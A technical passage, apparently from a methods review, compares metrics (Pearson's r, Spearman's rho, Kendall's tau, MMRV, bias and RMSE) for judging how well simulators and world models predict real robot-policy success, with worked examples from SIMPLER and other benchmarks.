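Pearson's *r* is always 1 when the policies produce only two distinct points and one point is higher in both real and simulated success. This happened in SIMPLER's block-stacking task, in which a WidowX arm has to put a green block on a yellow one. RT-1-X and Octo-Base never succeeded, either on the real robot or in simulation, so both sit at (0, 0). Octo-Small succeeded in 3 of 24 real attempts (12.5%) and in 4.2% of simulated ones. The reported *r* of 1.000 would have been the same if Octo-Small had any other nonzero success rate in simulation, even 100%, and undefined if it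 had never succeeded there.

Li and colleagues average *r* over the four WidowX tasks, so this 1.000 has the same weight as each of the other results. The average is 0.848 with block stacking and 0.797 without it. The simulator correctly predicts that two policies fail at block stacking and a third sometimes succeeds. That is useful, but much less so than a perfect correlation suggests.

Li and colleagues also recorded partial success, measured as how often each policy at least grasped the green block. The real rates were 0%, 29.2% and 58.3% for RT-1-X, Octo-Base and Octo-Small, and the simulated rates were 8.3%, 31.9% and 40.3%. The resulting *r* of 0.964 is lower than 1.000 but is considerably better evidence, because the three points could have failed to line up.

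### Curved relationships

Li and colleagues' other objection was to the penalty for curvature. Here is an invented case with five policies and two proxies:

| | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 | *r* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | |
| Harsh proxy | 0% | 1% | 6% | 24% | 66% | 0.88 |
| Proxy with a swap | 10% | 30% | 50% | 75% | 70% | 0.96 |

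The harsh proxy ranks every policy correctly, but the other proxy has a higher *r* even though it swaps the best two. A developer who trusted the other proxy would deploy a policy that succeeds 70% of the time instead of one that succeeds 90% of the time.

It is less clear how often this matters. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, notes that SRCC captures only linear correlation and suggests that this may not be much of a restriction in practice. That seems right when success rates are in the middle of the scale both in the proxy and in reality. But success rates can't go below 0% or above 100%, so a proxy that is much easier or harder than reality will bunch the policies' scores together at one end, as the contest version of Habitat did. *PolaRiS* reports a more recent case with the simulation benchmark Libero, where nearly all the policies tested scored between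 90% and 95%, while their real performance ranged from poor to very good.

In cases like these, the penalty is partly justified. The harsh proxy in the table separates its two weakest policies by one percentage point, although their real rates are 20 points apart. Fifty simulated rollouts per policy would usually be too few to distinguish them.

### The case for keeping *r*

Rank correlation ignores the size of the differences between policies, which is the best reason to keep reporting *r*. For example, a developer might have three successive versions of a policy with real success rates of 30%, 32% and 80%. One proxy gives them 25%, 28% and 70%, and another gives them 25%, 68% and 70%. Both proxies rank the versions correctly, so both have a perfect rank correlation. But the second proxy would lead the developer to think that the first change to the policy was a breakthrough and the next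 was hardly worth making, when the reverse is true. The first proxy has an *r* of more than 0.99, and the second has an *r* of 0.56.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* keeps *r* for much the same reason, to check whether simulated scores follow the size of real differences as well as their direction. Because *r* ignores scale, it measures only relative size. When *r* is high, a gap twice as large in the proxy is usually about twice as large in reality, but the slope of the line is needed to convert proxy points into real percentage points.

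## Spearman correlation and agreement in order

Spearman's rank correlation, written $\rho$ (rho), is the Pearson correlation *r* between the policies' ranks by real success rate and their ranks by proxy score. It is 1 if the two orders are identical and -1 if one is the reverse of the other.

When no policies tie, both lists contain the numbers 1 to $N$, so their averages and spreads are known in advance and the formula shortens to

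$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}{N(N^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the difference between policy $i$'s two ranks. Here are the ranks for two of the SIMPLER tasks:

| Policy | Coke Can, real | Coke Can, sim | $d^2$ | Move Near, real | Move Near, sim | $d^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (Converged) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| RT-1 (15%) | 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| RT-1-X | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
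| RT-2-X | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Octo-Base | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| RT-1 (Begin) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

On Pick Coke Can, the simulator reverses the order of the best three policies and ranks the other three correctly. The squared rank differences sum to 8, so $\rho = 1 - 48/210 = 0.77$. On Move Near, it only swaps the worst two, so the sum is 2 and $\rho$ is 0.94. Pearson's *r* is instead higher for Pick Coke Can (0.976) than for Move Near (0.855).

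### Ties

Tied policies each get the average of the places they occupy. In SIMPLER's longer task, where the robot opens a drawer and puts an apple in it, RT-1 (Converged) and RT-1 (15%) each succeeded in 5 of 27 real attempts. They occupy second and third place, so both get rank 2.5. Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin) never succeeded, either on the robot or in simulation, so both get rank 5.5 in both lists.

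The short formula is not exact when there are ties, so the safe method is to compute *r* on the averaged ranks. For the apple task the difference is tiny (0.985 against 0.986). But if a proxy gave every policy the same score, the short formula would give 0.5 for any number of policies, even though the proxy had not ordered them. The full calculation would leave $\rho$ undefined. *H2RBench* gives the short formula, although two of its four methods tie on its longest task because neither ever completed it in simulation. With 16 method-task pairs, a few ties make little difference.

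The apple task also has a $\rho$ below 1, although no pair is in the wrong order and MMRV is zero. The simulator separated the two RT-1 checkpoints that tied in reality, which lowers $\rho$ slightly. Each checkpoint succeeded in 5 of 27 real attempts, which is weak evidence that they are equally good, so I wouldn't treat the separation as a simulator error.

Ties also occur with world models. *RoboWorld* reports a $\rho$ of 0.970 for its eight policies. Without ties, the nearest possible values are 0.976 and 0.952, so at least two of its policies must have tied.

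### Kendall's tau

Kendall's tau ($\tau$), another measure of agreement in order, is the number of policy pairs in the right order minus the number in the wrong order, divided by the total number of pairs. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) points out that the share of pairs in the wrong order is $(1-\tau)/2$. On Coke Can, the simulator gets 12 of the 15 pairs right and 3 wrong, so $\tau$ is 0.60. On Move Near, it gets 14 right and 1 wrong, so $\tau$ is 0.87.

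Unlike $\tau$, $\rho$ squares the rank differences, so one policy ranked far from its correct place lowers it more than several ranked slightly off. If the three wrong pairs on Coke Can had been three separate swaps of neighbouring policies, $\rho$ would have been 0.83 instead of 0.77, while $\tau$ would still have been 0.60.

With ties, the plain version of $\tau$ can't reach 1, so researchers often use a variant called tau-b. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses it because ties are common in its rankings. Tau-b leaves tied pairs out of the total:

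$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{U_R\,U_S}}$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs in the right and wrong order, and $U_R$ and $U_S$ are the numbers of pairs without a tie in the real list and in the proxy's list. For the apple task this gives 0.96, compared with 0.87 for the plain version.

The choice between $\rho$ and $\tau$ rarely matters much. *Quantifying Protocol-Induced Uncertainty in Comparative Predictive-Model Evaluation* (2026), a study of air-pollution forecasts, favors $\tau$ because each wrongly ordered pair is a concrete mistake about which model is better, but says $\rho$ should support the same conclusions. Robotics papers mostly report $\rho$, and a few, such as *Pelican-Sim 1.0* (2026), report both.

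### Distortions that leave the order intact

Strictly increasing transformations of the proxy's scores, such as halving them, squaring them or taking logarithms, leave $\rho$ unchanged because they leave the ranks unchanged. In the earlier invented example of a curved relationship, $\rho$ is 1 for the harsh proxy that ordered all five policies correctly and 0.9 for the proxy that swapped the best two, whereas Pearson's *r* was higher for the proxy with the swap.

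Spearman correlation is especially useful when the proxy's scores aren't success rates. *RACE* (Kim, Nah and Lee, 2026) scores a policy by comparing its proposed actions with those in recorded successful runs. It ignores small deviations, and after a large one it gives less weight to the rest of the run. The score lies between 0 and 1, but it only has to put the checkpoints in order, and a score of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of success. Over 12 checkpoints per training run, with success measured in a simulator, the score's average $\rho$ was 0.83, compared with 0.52 for ordinary validation loss.

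*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) uses $\rho$ for the same purpose on a real arm, and checks whether differences in the amount of training data inflate it. Training on more demonstrations tends to lower a policy's error and raise its success rate. Across checkpoints trained on different amounts of data, error and success rate can therefore be strongly rank-correlated even if the error is useless for choosing between policies trained on the same amount. The study recomputes $\rho$ after subtracting the average for each amount of data, to see whether the error still predicts which training run did better.

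A distortion is harmless only if it acts on all the policies alike. *World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (2026) observes that a world model can underestimate every policy by the same amount and still get every comparison right, because ranking depends on the difference between two policies' biases. Write the proxy score as $S_i = R_i + b_i$, where $b_i$ is the proxy's error for policy $i$. If policy $i$ is really better than policy $j$, the proxy puts them in the right order when

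$$R_i - R_j > b_j - b_i$$

On Move Near, SIMPLER underestimates Octo-Base by 30.8 percentage points and overestimates RT-1 (Begin) by 3.3. Together, these errors total 34.1 points, slightly more than Octo-Base's real lead of 33.3, so SIMPLER ranks RT-1 (Begin) higher.

*PrimeSim* (2026) tested world models on eight policies, using a conventional simulator in place of reality. PrimeSim's own world model ranked all eight correctly. A rival world model had a $\rho$ of 0.90 but ranked the best policy below the second and third best. The three policies had success rates of 79%, 82% and 85%, and the rival model underrated them by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points, which puts them at 67.0%, 69.3% and 66.7%.

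### The size of a swap

The SIMPLER results also show what $\rho$ does not measure. In the third row, the task of opening or closing a drawer, the simulator reverses the order of RT-1 (15%) and RT-1-X.

| Task | $\rho$ | $\tau$ | Pairs in the wrong order | Largest real gap in such a pair | MMRV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 0.77 | 0.60 | 3 of 15 | 7 points | 0.031 |
| Move Near | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1 of 15 | 33 points | 0.111 |
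| Open or close drawer | 0.94 | 0.87 | 1 of 15 | 17 points | 0.055 |

Coke Can has the lowest $\rho$, but its ranking errors are the least serious. The three policies that the simulator ranked in the wrong order perform almost equally well in reality, and any of them would have been a good choice. On Move Near, the simulator ranked a policy that succeeded once in 60 real attempts above one that succeeded 21 times. The two policies swapped on the drawer task differ by half as much as those on Move Near, but $\rho$ and $\tau$ are the same for both tasks.

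The Move Near swap comes from a small difference in simulation, where RT-1 (Begin) succeeded in 5.0% of attempts and Octo-Base in 4.2%. Ranks discard the size of this difference too, so a swap gets the same penalty whether the proxy scores the two policies almost equally or far apart.

The Move Near error is at the bottom of the ranking, and few developers would want either policy. But $\rho$ doesn't reflect this, since swapping the best two policies would have lowered it by exactly as much.

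### Small sets of policies

Without ties, the sum of squared rank differences is always an even number, so the possible values of $\rho$ are at least $12/(N(N^2-1))$ apart. A swap of two neighbours in an otherwise correct order costs exactly this much, whatever the gap between them:

| Policies | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of one adjacent swap | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.057 | 0.024 | 0.003 |

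SIMPLER's tests on the WidowX arm used only three policies. On the task of putting a carrot on a plate, the best two policies succeeded in 6 and 2 of 24 real attempts, but the simulator ranked them in reverse order, which lowered $\rho$ to 0.5. With eight policies, the same swap alone would have lowered $\rho$ only to 0.98.

*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* tests five policies in three simulators. Every $\rho$ it reports for a single kind of change to the scene or the instructions is a multiple of 0.1. REALM, the simulator that did best overall, had a $\rho$ of 0.9 for layout changes because it swapped the second- and third-place policies. Its MMRV of 0.008 implies those two policies were only 2 points apart in reality.

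Two results from the study have the same $\rho$ of 0.7. When the scene's appearance changed, SIMPLER ranked one policy above two better ones. With unfamiliar objects, REALM made the same kind of error with a different policy. MMRV was 0.102 for SIMPLER and 0.023 for REALM, because the policies that SIMPLER misordered differed much more in real-world performance.

Averages can make $\rho$ look more precise than it is. The same study fine-tuned the policies on a little data from REALM, and the average $\rho$ rose from 0.700 to 0.875. Over four rankings of five policies, that is a total of seven steps of 0.1. The change may well be real, as MMRV also halved, but the third decimal place means nothing. (How often a given $\rho$ would arise by chance is a separate problem, and a serious one with so few policies.)

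*H2RBench* has only four methods per task, which its researchers considered too few for stable rank statistics, so they pooled all 16 method-task pairs into one ranking. $\rho$ was 0.940 for methods trained only on robot demonstrations and 0.851 when they also learned from human videos. Pooling makes the gaps between possible values of $\rho$ very small, but it also changes what $\rho$ measures, since a simulator can now raise $\rho$ by reproducing differences in difficulty between tasks.

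### The dispute over reporting rho

Li and colleagues illustrate their objection to $\rho$ with two imaginary simulators that each put one pair of policies in the wrong order. In one, the two policies perform almost equally well in reality, and in the other their real performance differs widely. Both simulators get the same $\rho$, though the first is clearly more useful. The team reported no Spearman values, and *SimFoundry* (2026) follows them in using only Pearson's *r* and MMRV.

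*A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* accepts the objection but still reports $\rho$. It argues that choosing a policy is often a relative decision, so a simulator is useful if it indicates which policy is better, even when its success rates are wrong. Spearman's $\rho$ measures this agreement in order directly. *GigaWorld-1* (2026) likewise holds that a world model should preserve the real ranking of policies, but the "ranking correlation" it defines is a correlation of the success rates themselves. It writes this as $\rho$, and *SimFoundry* uses the same letter for Pearson's *r*, so readers should check the definition before comparing values.

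Another reason to report $\rho$ is that MMRV is bound to be small when all the policies perform about equally well. For the three best Coke Can policies alone, MMRV is 0.063, which looks good, but $\rho$ is -1 because the simulator ranks them in reverse order. A developer choosing among those three should know this, and also that the real results are too close to establish the true order, so the -1 is weak evidence against the simulator.

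Two measures can also have the same MMRV but different values of $\rho$. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, validation loss and a rival measure both had an average MMRV of 0.042, but $\rho$ was 0.52 for one and 0.60 for the other. That difference is small compared with the uncertainty, as the 95% interval for the 0.52 runs from 0.01 to 0.93.

One weakness of the ordinal argument is that Spearman's $\rho$ scores the whole order, while a developer usually deploys only the top policy. In the five-policy study, the simulators REALM and VLA-Arena show the difference. REALM had a $\rho$ of 0.6 under changes in appearance but ranked the wrong policy first, while VLA-Arena had a lower $\rho$ of 0.5 with unfamiliar objects but ranked the right one first.

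## Mean maximum rank violation and the size of ordering errors

MMRV compares every pair of policies, as Kendall's tau does, but it weighs each wrong pair by the real performance gap between the two policies. For policies $i$ and $j$, with real success rates $R_i$ and $R_j$ and proxy scores $S_i$ and $S_j$, Li and colleagues define a rank violation, written here as $v_{ij}$:

$$v_{ij} = \begin{cases} |R_i - R_j| & \text{if } (S_i < S_j) \neq (R_i < R_j) \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

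If $m_i$ is the largest violation that involves policy $i$, then

$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{m_1 + m_2 + \cdots + m_N}{N}$$

The condition for a violation is that the proxy and the real trials disagree about whether $i$ is worse than $j$. Leaving ties aside for now, the calculation has four steps:

1. Take each pair of policies and check whether the proxy puts them in the same order as the real trials.
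2. If the order is wrong, charge both policies the difference between their real success rates. If it is right, charge nothing.
3. For each policy, keep only its largest charge.
4. Average these charges over all the policies, including those with a charge of zero.

### Two tasks worked by hand

On Pick Coke Can, SIMPLER puts three pairs in the wrong order, all of them among the best three policies:

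| Pair in the wrong order | Real success rates | Charge to each policy |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1 (15%) and RT-1 (Converged) | 0.920 and 0.853 | 0.067 |
| RT-2-X and RT-1 (Converged) | 0.907 and 0.853 | 0.054 |
| RT-1 (15%) and RT-2-X | 0.920 and 0.907 | 0.013 |

The maximum rank violation is 0.067 for RT-1 (15%), 0.067 for RT-1 (Converged), 0.054 for RT-2-X and 0 for the other three policies. The six values add up to 0.188, and dividing by 6 gives an MMRV of 0.031.

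The 0.013 in the last row does not affect the score, because both policies already have a larger rank violation from another pair. If the simulator had ordered that pair correctly, MMRV would still be 0.031. MMRV does not count mistakes, because it keeps only each policy's largest violation. A policy that the proxy misorders against five others may therefore add no more to the score than one it misorders against a single other policy.

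On Move Near, the proxy evaluation misorders only one pair of policies, Octo-Base and RT-1 (Begin), which succeed in 35.0% and 1.7% of real attempts. Each has a maximum rank violation of 0.333, the difference between those success rates. The other four policies have a violation of zero, so the mean over all six is 0.111.

Coke Can therefore scores better on MMRV, while Move Near scores better on Spearman's $\rho$ (0.94 against 0.77). For most purposes MMRV is the better guide here, because the mistakes on Coke Can are much smaller.

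MMRV also has weaknesses, and Li and colleagues' published success rates are detailed enough to show them. Most of the figures in the rest of this section are new calculations from those rates.

### Dilution by averaging

If a proxy misorders only one pair of policies, and the real gap between them is $g$, MMRV is $2g/N$. With six policies, this is a third of the gap, so a 33-point mistake on Move Near gives 0.111. The WidowX carrot task has only three policies, so MMRV is two-thirds of the gap. There, SIMPLER swaps two policies whose real rates differ by 16.7 points, which again gives 0.111, although the mistake is half the size.

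Adding policies that the proxy ranks correctly lowers MMRV without correcting any errors. Li and colleagues trained another version of RT-1 only on can-picking demonstrations and added it to the six policies on the can task. It came fifth of seven both on the real robot and in simulation, and MMRV fell from 0.031 to 0.027. The maximum rank violations of the original six policies did not change, but their sum was now divided by 7 instead of 6.

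The team took the result as evidence that SIMPLER also works for policies trained on less data. That is reasonable for ranking, since the simulator could have misplaced the new policy and did not. But it underestimated the policy's success rate by 28 percentage points (0.403 in simulation against a real rate of 0.680), a larger error than for any of the original six policies. Pearson's *r* worsened from 0.976 to 0.959, while MMRV improved.

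Anyone could lower MMRV further by adding more weak policies. Six more of varying weakness, all ranked correctly, would halve the original score to 0.016.

Averaging over tasks dilutes mistakes further. *H2RBench* computes MMRV over the four methods in each task, then averages over all its tasks. If there were four tasks, for example, a single wrong pair in one of them would contribute only an eighth of its real gap, so a 40-point mistake would add 0.05. *SimFoundry* reports a mean MMRV of 0.018 over seven tasks, which could come from many small errors or from a single 32-point mistake on a task with five policies. The difference would matter a lot to someone choosing a policy, but it can't be seen from the average alone.

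The remedy is to report the largest single violation next to MMRV. Adding correctly ranked policies does not lower this value, and the MMRV calculation already produces it.

### A ceiling that depends on the policy set

Papers commonly give the range of MMRV as 0 to 1. Examples include *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* and *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025), which tests a world model for a surgical robot. No set of success rates can produce a value outside this range, but MMRV can reach 1 only if every policy in the set either always succeeds or always fails in reality, with at least one of each.

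For an actual policy set, the ceiling is lower. A policy's maximum rank violation can't exceed the gap in real performance between it and the policy furthest from it, so the highest possible MMRV is the average of those gaps. On Coke Can, the gaps are 0.787 for the best and worst policies and between 0.627 and 0.774 for the other four, which gives a ceiling of 0.72. A proxy would score 0.72 if it reversed the whole order, but also if it swapped only the best and worst policies.

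The maximum possible mean maximum rank violation falls as the policies' performance becomes more similar. It is 0.14 for the best four Coke Can policies and 0.063 for the best three, whose order SIMPLER reverses.

The same problem appears in published results for validation error. On the WidowX eggplant task, where the robot moves an eggplant into a basket, validation error ranked the three policies in exactly reverse order, with an *r* of -1.000 and an MMRV of 0.366. On Coke Can, validation error had an *r* of 0.464 but a higher MMRV of 0.412. Comparing the two MMRV scores without accounting for the maximum possible on each task makes the complete reversal look like the better result.

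On block stacking, an even more extreme case, the only policy that succeeded in reality did so 12.5% of the time, so MMRV can't exceed 0.125. Validation error scored 0.125, the worst possible value. SIMPLER scored nearly the same on Move Near, 0.111, even though it ordered 14 of 15 pairs correctly there.

Plotting MMRV as if it had a fixed scale is therefore risky. Zhou and colleagues plot 1 − MMRV, so that higher is better, in the same chart as their correlations. On that scale, the reversed ranking of the eggplant policies would get 0.63, which looks like moderate agreement.

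Two proxies can still be compared fairly by MMRV on the same policies and real results, because the ceiling and dilution are the same for both. On Coke Can, for example, SIMPLER's 0.031 can be compared with validation error's 0.412. Comparing MMRV values from different papers can mislead, as can judging a value good because it is close to zero.

### Ties

The formula uses a strict inequality, so when the proxy gives two policies the same score, only the worse policy is penalized. Suppose policy $i$ is really worse than policy $j$. Then $R_i < R_j$ is true but $S_i < S_j$ is false, so the formula penalizes $i$ by the gap between $R_i$ and $R_j$. With the roles exchanged, $R_j < R_i$ and $S_j < S_i$ are both false, so $j$ gets no penalty.

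For a single pair this is a sensible outcome, since a tie costs half as much as a swap. It works less well when there are many ties. If a proxy gives every policy the same score, each policy pays for its distance from the best one, and MMRV becomes

$$\text{MMRV}_{\text{constant}} = R_{\max} - \bar R$$

On Coke Can this is 0.920 minus 0.644, or about 0.28. A proxy that ranked nothing would therefore beat validation error, which scored 0.412. Such a proxy is plausible, because a simulator that is much too hard or has a broken controller may give every policy a success rate of zero.

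The result also depends on the direction of the inequality. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) writes the formula with ">" in place of "<" and states that this follows SIMPLER's official code. When the proxy ties two policies, the violation then counts against the better policy instead of the worse one. A constant proxy's score becomes the mean real rate minus the lowest, which is about 0.51 on Coke Can, and it no longer beats validation error. The two versions give the same value if the proxy has no ties but can differ by almost a factor of two if it does, so a paper should state which it uses.

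*YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026) has a clearer rule, although for a simpler score. It compares two policies at a time, in different scenes and tasks, and reports the share of comparisons in which the simulator favours the same policy as the real trials. A tie in simulation stays in the total and counts as a failure to pick the winner, even when both policies failed every simulated attempt. Ties in reality have no right answer, so the study leaves them out of the score and reports them separately. (MMRV ignores real ties automatically, because their gap is zero.)

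A tie also affects one of SIMPLER's published figures. In the test of visual matching with three policies, the version that matched the background and drawer but not the robot gave two policies the same simulated rate for opening drawers, 0.444. Their real rates differ by 0.111. The formula counts this violation for only one policy and averages over all three, which gives 0.037, but the study's table lists the full 0.111. Rounding can't explain the difference, since even a full swap of the two policies would give only 0.074. The study then averages opening and closing to get the 0.142 it reports for this version. With the formula's value, the average would be 0.105. This is still worse than the 0.087 for no matching, so the finding that partial matching can hurt still holds, but by a smaller margin.

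### Errors that leave the order unchanged

Like Spearman's $\rho$, MMRV uses the proxy's scores only to rank the policies, so a proxy can have an MMRV of zero even when its success rates are badly wrong. *Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* therefore reports both MMRV and the average signed difference between simulated and real success rates.

MMRV also doesn't account for how narrowly the proxy misordered a pair. The penalty is small only when the two policies perform similarly in reality. When they are far apart in reality but nearly level in the proxy, a tiny change in proxy scores can reverse their order and increase both policies' maximum violations by the full real gap.

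The drawer task has an example. Li and colleagues varied the friction of the cabinet's joints over six settings. MMRV was 0.055 at five of them and 0.105 at the other, while *r* stayed between 0.903 and 0.941 throughout. The likely cause is a swap of RT-2-X and Octo-Base. Their simulated rates are normally 25.0% and 22.7%, but their real rates are 48.1% and 33.3%, and swapping them would raise MMRV by almost exactly the observed amount. Neither the jump to 0.105 nor the return to 0.055 at the next setting is good evidence of a change in the simulator's quality. (Chance differences between trials can flip such pairs too, which is a matter of sampling noise.)

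MMRV also does not account for where in the ranking a mistake occurs. A developer who plans to deploy only the top policy needs to know its regret, which is the real performance lost by trusting the proxy's first choice, and MMRV does not measure this.

### The unit of the score

MMRV has the same unit as the real scores it is computed from, which are usually success rates. When the scores measure something else, MMRV has a different meaning, and two recent world-model papers show how confusing this can be.

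*OSCAR* (Wu and Gao, 2026) tested three versions of a video world model on seven policies from RoboArena, the leaderboard of real-world trials. The versions differ in how they represent the robot's planned movements. MMRV was 1.429 with a compressed code for the movements, 0.714 with a full rendering of the robot's body, and 0.571 with a drawing of its skeleton, the method the paper adopted.

MMRV cannot exceed 1 when it is computed on success rates, but Wu and Gao computed it on the policies' ranks, from first to seventh. Their MMRV of 1.429 means that a policy's worst misordering spans about 1.4 places on average. They give the range as 0 to 6, but the maximum under the standard formula is 33/7, or about 4.7, which occurs when the ranking is completely reversed.

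Tu and colleagues tested their own world model, HF-WM, on six policies from the same leaderboard and reported an MMRV of 0.002, computed on success rates from 90 real sessions per policy. The model predicted the same rate for two policies, one of which had succeeded in one more real session than the other. This counts as a rank violation of 1/90 for only one of the two, and averaging over all six policies gives 0.0019. The reported rank correlations imply that the model also separated two policies that had tied in reality, but that adds nothing to the MMRV.

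Mean maximum rank violation is in places for OSCAR and in shares of attempts for HF-WM, and converting between them requires the real success rates. The almost 300-fold difference between the two values therefore does not mean that OSCAR's misorderings are that much worse. Spearman's $\rho$, which is on the same scale in both papers, was 0.750 for OSCAR's adopted version and 0.956 for HF-WM, though the policies and sessions were not identical.

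Using ranks also defeats the purpose of MMRV, because it discards the real performance gaps that the metric was designed to weigh.

OSCAR reports an MMRV of 0.571 (4/7). With seven untied policies, that value can only come from two separate swaps of neighbours, which would give a $\rho$ of 0.93. Wu and Gao report 0.750, so they must have used a different formula or different rankings for the two scores. Their comparison between the three versions may still hold, since $\rho$ also favours the skeleton drawings, but the values themselves are hard to interpret.

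### Baselines

A few reference values make MMRV much easier to read, and they require only the real success rates. The score for a complete reversal is the ceiling. The score for a constant proxy indicates what a proxy can get without ranking anything, under the paper's rule for ties. A third useful value is the average score over all possible orders of the policies, which is what a proxy would get by guessing. Here they are for four of the SIMPLER tasks, using the "<" version of the formula:

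| Task | MMRV, SIMPLER | Largest violation, SIMPLER | MMRV, validation error | Constant proxy | Random order | Full reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 0.031 | 0.067 | 0.412 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.72 |
| Move Near | 0.111 | 0.333 | 0.408 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Open or close drawer | 0.055 | 0.167 | 0.346 | 0.35 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| Put carrot on plate | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.194 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 |

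Validation error has similar scores on Coke Can (0.412) and Move Near (0.408). The Coke Can score is somewhat better than guessing, which fits the positive correlation of 0.464 on that task, but the Move Near score is what guessing would achieve. The constant proxy does better than guessing on all three six-policy tasks because of the tie rule, which is a good reason not to use that proxy as the only baseline.

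SIMPLER's results on the three Google Robot tasks are still good when compared with the baselines, with an MMRV between 4% and 19% of the highest possible value. The carrot result looks much weaker because its MMRV of 0.111, though the same as on Move Near, is half the highest possible value and only slightly below the 0.13 that a random order would average.

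## Accuracy of absolute success estimates

On Pick Coke Can, SIMPLER gives RT-1 (15%) a success rate of 71%, but its success rate on the real robot was 92%. None of the three scores covered so far directly measures this kind of error, so anyone who wants to know how often a policy will fail needs measures that compare simulated and real success rates.

Papers can easily leave out measures of absolute error. *Persistent Robot World Models* (Bardhan, Drozdik and colleagues, 2026) compares its world model with Ctrl-World by correlation (0.822 against 0.796) and MMRV (0.006 against 0.053). Neither of the new model's scores would change if its success estimates were all 20 percentage points higher.

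### Bias and average error

The three usual summaries of the proxy's errors, $b_i = S_i - R_i$, are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i \qquad \text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |b_i| \qquad \text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} b_i^2}$$

Bias is the mean signed error, so a positive value means that the proxy overestimates the policies' success on average. The mean absolute error (MAE) averages the errors' absolute values, so errors in opposite directions can't cancel. The root mean squared error (RMSE) gives extra weight to large errors.

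For the six Coke Can policies, in the order of the earlier tables, the errors are +0.4, -21.0, -19.3, -12.0, -12.3 and -10.6 percentage points. The bias is -12.5 points and the MAE is 12.6. They are almost the same size because the simulator underrates every policy but one. Here are the results for three tasks, calculated from the success rates that Li and colleagues published:

| Task | *r* | Bias | MAE | RMSE | Largest error |
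|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 0.976 | -12.5 | 12.6 | 14.3 | 21.0 |
| Move Near | 0.855 | -13.0 | 15.7 | 18.5 | 30.8 |
| Open or close drawer | 0.915 | -10.0 | 14.7 | 16.2 | 23.1 |

The drawer task has the smallest bias but not the smallest MAE. The simulator overrates RT-1 (Begin) by 13.9 points on this task, which offsets some of the underestimates. Without that policy, whose real trials stopped after two attempts, the bias would be -14.8.

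Averages over policies can also hide a poor estimate. On the WidowX block-stacking task, the MAE is only 2.8 points because two of the three policies failed every attempt in both reality and simulation. The remaining policy's success rate in simulation was a third of its real rate.

### Slope and intercept

A straight line fitted through the points shows whether the error changes with the policy's ability. If the line predicts the proxy score from the real rate, its slope and intercept are

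$$\beta = r\,\frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_R} \qquad \alpha = \bar S - \beta \bar R$$

where $\sigma_S$ and $\sigma_R$ are the standard deviations of the proxy scores and the real rates. A perfect proxy has a slope of 1, an intercept of 0 and no scatter around the line.

On Coke Can, the slope is 0.98 and the intercept is -11 points, so the simulator underestimates success by roughly the same amount for weak and strong policies. On the drawer task, the slope is 0.69 and the intercept is +6 points, which suggests that the simulator understates the differences between policies. Most of this effect again comes from the stopped policy, without which the slope is 0.94.

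Scatter also lowers the slope, so a slope below 1 does not prove that simulation squeezes the policies' scores together. On Move Near, the slope is 0.92 even though the scores are slightly more spread out in simulation (standard deviation 25 points) than in reality (23 points).

Because of scatter, a researcher who wants to predict a real rate from a simulated one should also fit a new line, with the real rate as the outcome, rather than invert the first line. For the drawer task, the new line has a slope of 1.22, whereas inverting the first would give 1.45.

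Testing whether the slope differs from 1 and the intercept from 0 is a poor check of agreement. An R-bloggers post, *Concordance Correlation Coefficient*, explains that the test can reject nearly perfect agreement when the scatter is tiny, and becomes less likely to reject agreement as the scatter grows. A noisy proxy is therefore more likely to pass.

### Splitting the squared error

The mean squared error (MSE) is the square of the RMSE. As with any set of numbers, the mean of the squared errors equals the squared mean plus the variance. The variance of $S_i - R_i$ is $\sigma_S^2 + \sigma_R^2 - 2r\sigma_S\sigma_R$, and rearranging that gives

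$$\text{MSE} = (\bar S - \bar R)^2 + (\sigma_S - \sigma_R)^2 + 2\sigma_S\sigma_R(1 - r)$$

The first term is the squared bias, the second is the squared difference in spread, and the third is scatter, which is zero only when *r* is 1. The standard deviations here divide by $N$, not $N-1$.

| Task | Bias | Difference in spread | Scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick Coke Can | 76% | 0% | 24% |
| Move Near | 50% | 1% | 49% |
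| Open or close drawer | 38% | 20% | 42% |

Pearson's *r* enters only the third term. It can be close to 1 while the other two are as large as the scale allows.

The split is also useful for deciding what to do about a proxy. A developer could remove the first term by adding a constant to every score. On Coke Can this would reduce the RMSE from 14.3 points to 6.9, but on Move Near only from 18.5 to 13.1. These are optimistic figures, since they use the same policies to estimate the bias and to check the result. (Correcting a proxy with a limited number of real trials is a subject of its own.)

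### Limits of agreement

Bland and Altman proposed describing disagreement by the range in which most individual errors fall. If $\bar b$ is the bias and $s$ is the standard deviation of the errors, now dividing by $N-1$, their limits of agreement are

$$\bar b - 2s \quad \text{and} \quad \bar b + 2s$$

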